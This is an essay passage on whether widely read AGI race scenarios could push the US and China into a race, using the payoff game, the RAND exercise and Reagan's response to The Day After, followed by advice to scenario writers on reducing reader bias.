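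Some people worry that scenarios about a race to build AGI could start one. Suppose a widely read American scenario describes a secret Chinese AGI project. Officials in Washington, fearing they will lose, start a crash program. Officials in Beijing see the program, and they have also read the scenario, in which the winner dominates the world, so they start a project like the one it describes. Each government then has real evidence for fears that came from the scenario.

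As in "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the chain of events depends on what leaders believe about AGI. In the Perry World House papers, Karl Mueller argues that a government might attack because it fears a disarming first strike enabled by AGI, even if AGI could never enable one. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralize its deterrent. Neither argument is evidence that published scenarios create such beliefs.

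The experiments give that claim some indirect support. In the business game, imagining different futures made players believe in a new strategy, and this belief led them to adopt it. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, participants' advice varied with their beliefs about AGI. But nobody seems to have traced a government's decision on AGI to a published scenario. This would be hard to do because governments also learn about AI progress from their own intelligence agencies and from AI companies' announcements, so a president who started a program after reading a scenario might have started it anyway.

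Warnings can also prompt restraint. In 1983, President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, so he took the same story as a reason for arms as well as for avoiding war. Four years later, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles, but the film deserves little credit for that.

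The lesson a government draws from a scenario probably depends on how large the scenario makes the prize and the danger seem. In the invented game described earlier, the winner got 10, the loser got 2 and a hasty program did harm of 4, and two careful countries had no reason to speed up. If a scenario convinced both governments that the winner would get 20, staying careful together would be worth 11 to each, but going fast alone would be worth 12.5, so each would have a reason to race. If the scenario also convinced them that the harm was 10, going fast alone would be worth only 8, and they would no longer have that reason.

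A vivid story about AGI can raise readers' estimates of both its value and its danger, since a technology powerful enough to be very valuable is also likely to be dangerous. One reader of CFG's "Arms Race" might conclude that the United States has to win quickly, and another that it should negotiate early. Governments also read each other's scenarios. If Beijing and Washington each know that the other has read a convincing account of how a race ends badly, each has somewhat more reason to think that an offer of talks is sincere.

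### Practices that reduce these errors

A team can ask readers about an outcome before showing them a story that leads to it, and ask for counts instead of percentages. It might put these questions next to each other: "Out of 100 futures in which AI keeps improving until 2030, in how many does China threaten Taiwan? In how many of the 100 does it do so because it is losing the AI race?" This makes it obvious that the second number can't be larger than the first. The evidence comes from the health survey, where counts and an extra question cut the error rate from 65 to 11 percent. Nobody has shown that the improvement would be as large for a long story about war.

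Given Tetlock's finding, if the scenarios exclude each other, readers should make their probabilities add up to 100 percent, including a share for futures that no scenario describes. They should also keep their estimates from before the exercise, because rescaling hides which ones went up. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a forecasting project that trained some participants in scenario development, including the rule that the options must add up to 100 percent. The training took less than an hour a year, and he considers it a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases worked.

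The order of the sessions matters too. If participants judge one scenario before they see its opposite, the contrast can't distort that judgement. But they shouldn't recommend policies at that point, because the transport experts' advice shifted toward whatever suited the scenario they had been given. A team can follow the transport workshops' timetable, with one scenario in the morning and all of them in the afternoon, and wait until the end of the day to ask what the government should do. It can also randomly assign some participants to an ordinary discussion without scenarios, to provide the control group that those workshops lacked.

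Deciding how much detail to include is harder. Phadnis and colleagues suspect that only very elaborate scenarios, with strong arguments for how events could unfold, will change the minds of experienced executives. Yet the Istanbul experiment suggests that detail makes a story seem more likely than it is. A reasonable compromise is to give detail about causes that readers can check, such as how long it would take to replace a country's chips, and to leave out details that only add color. Right after the story, the writers can identify its least likely step and remind readers that the whole story is even less likely.

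The history of RCP8.5 suggests that a caveat in the introduction isn't enough. Writers can put the caveat in every chart title and in the one-sentence summary that others are likely to copy, for example "An extreme case: China threatens Taiwan because it believes that second place in AGI would be permanent". They can also avoid names like "business as usual" or "baseline" unless they mean them.

There is too little evidence that scenarios cause races to justify keeping scenarios secret. But before publishing one, a team can ask someone who knows the rival government well what officials there would conclude from it about the rewards and dangers of AGI. If the scenario shows how a race begins, the team can describe a way out in equal detail. The team could also adapt the randomized comparison suggested earlier for Two Moonshots by giving serving officials different versions of one written scenario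 and asking them to choose between a crash program and talks.
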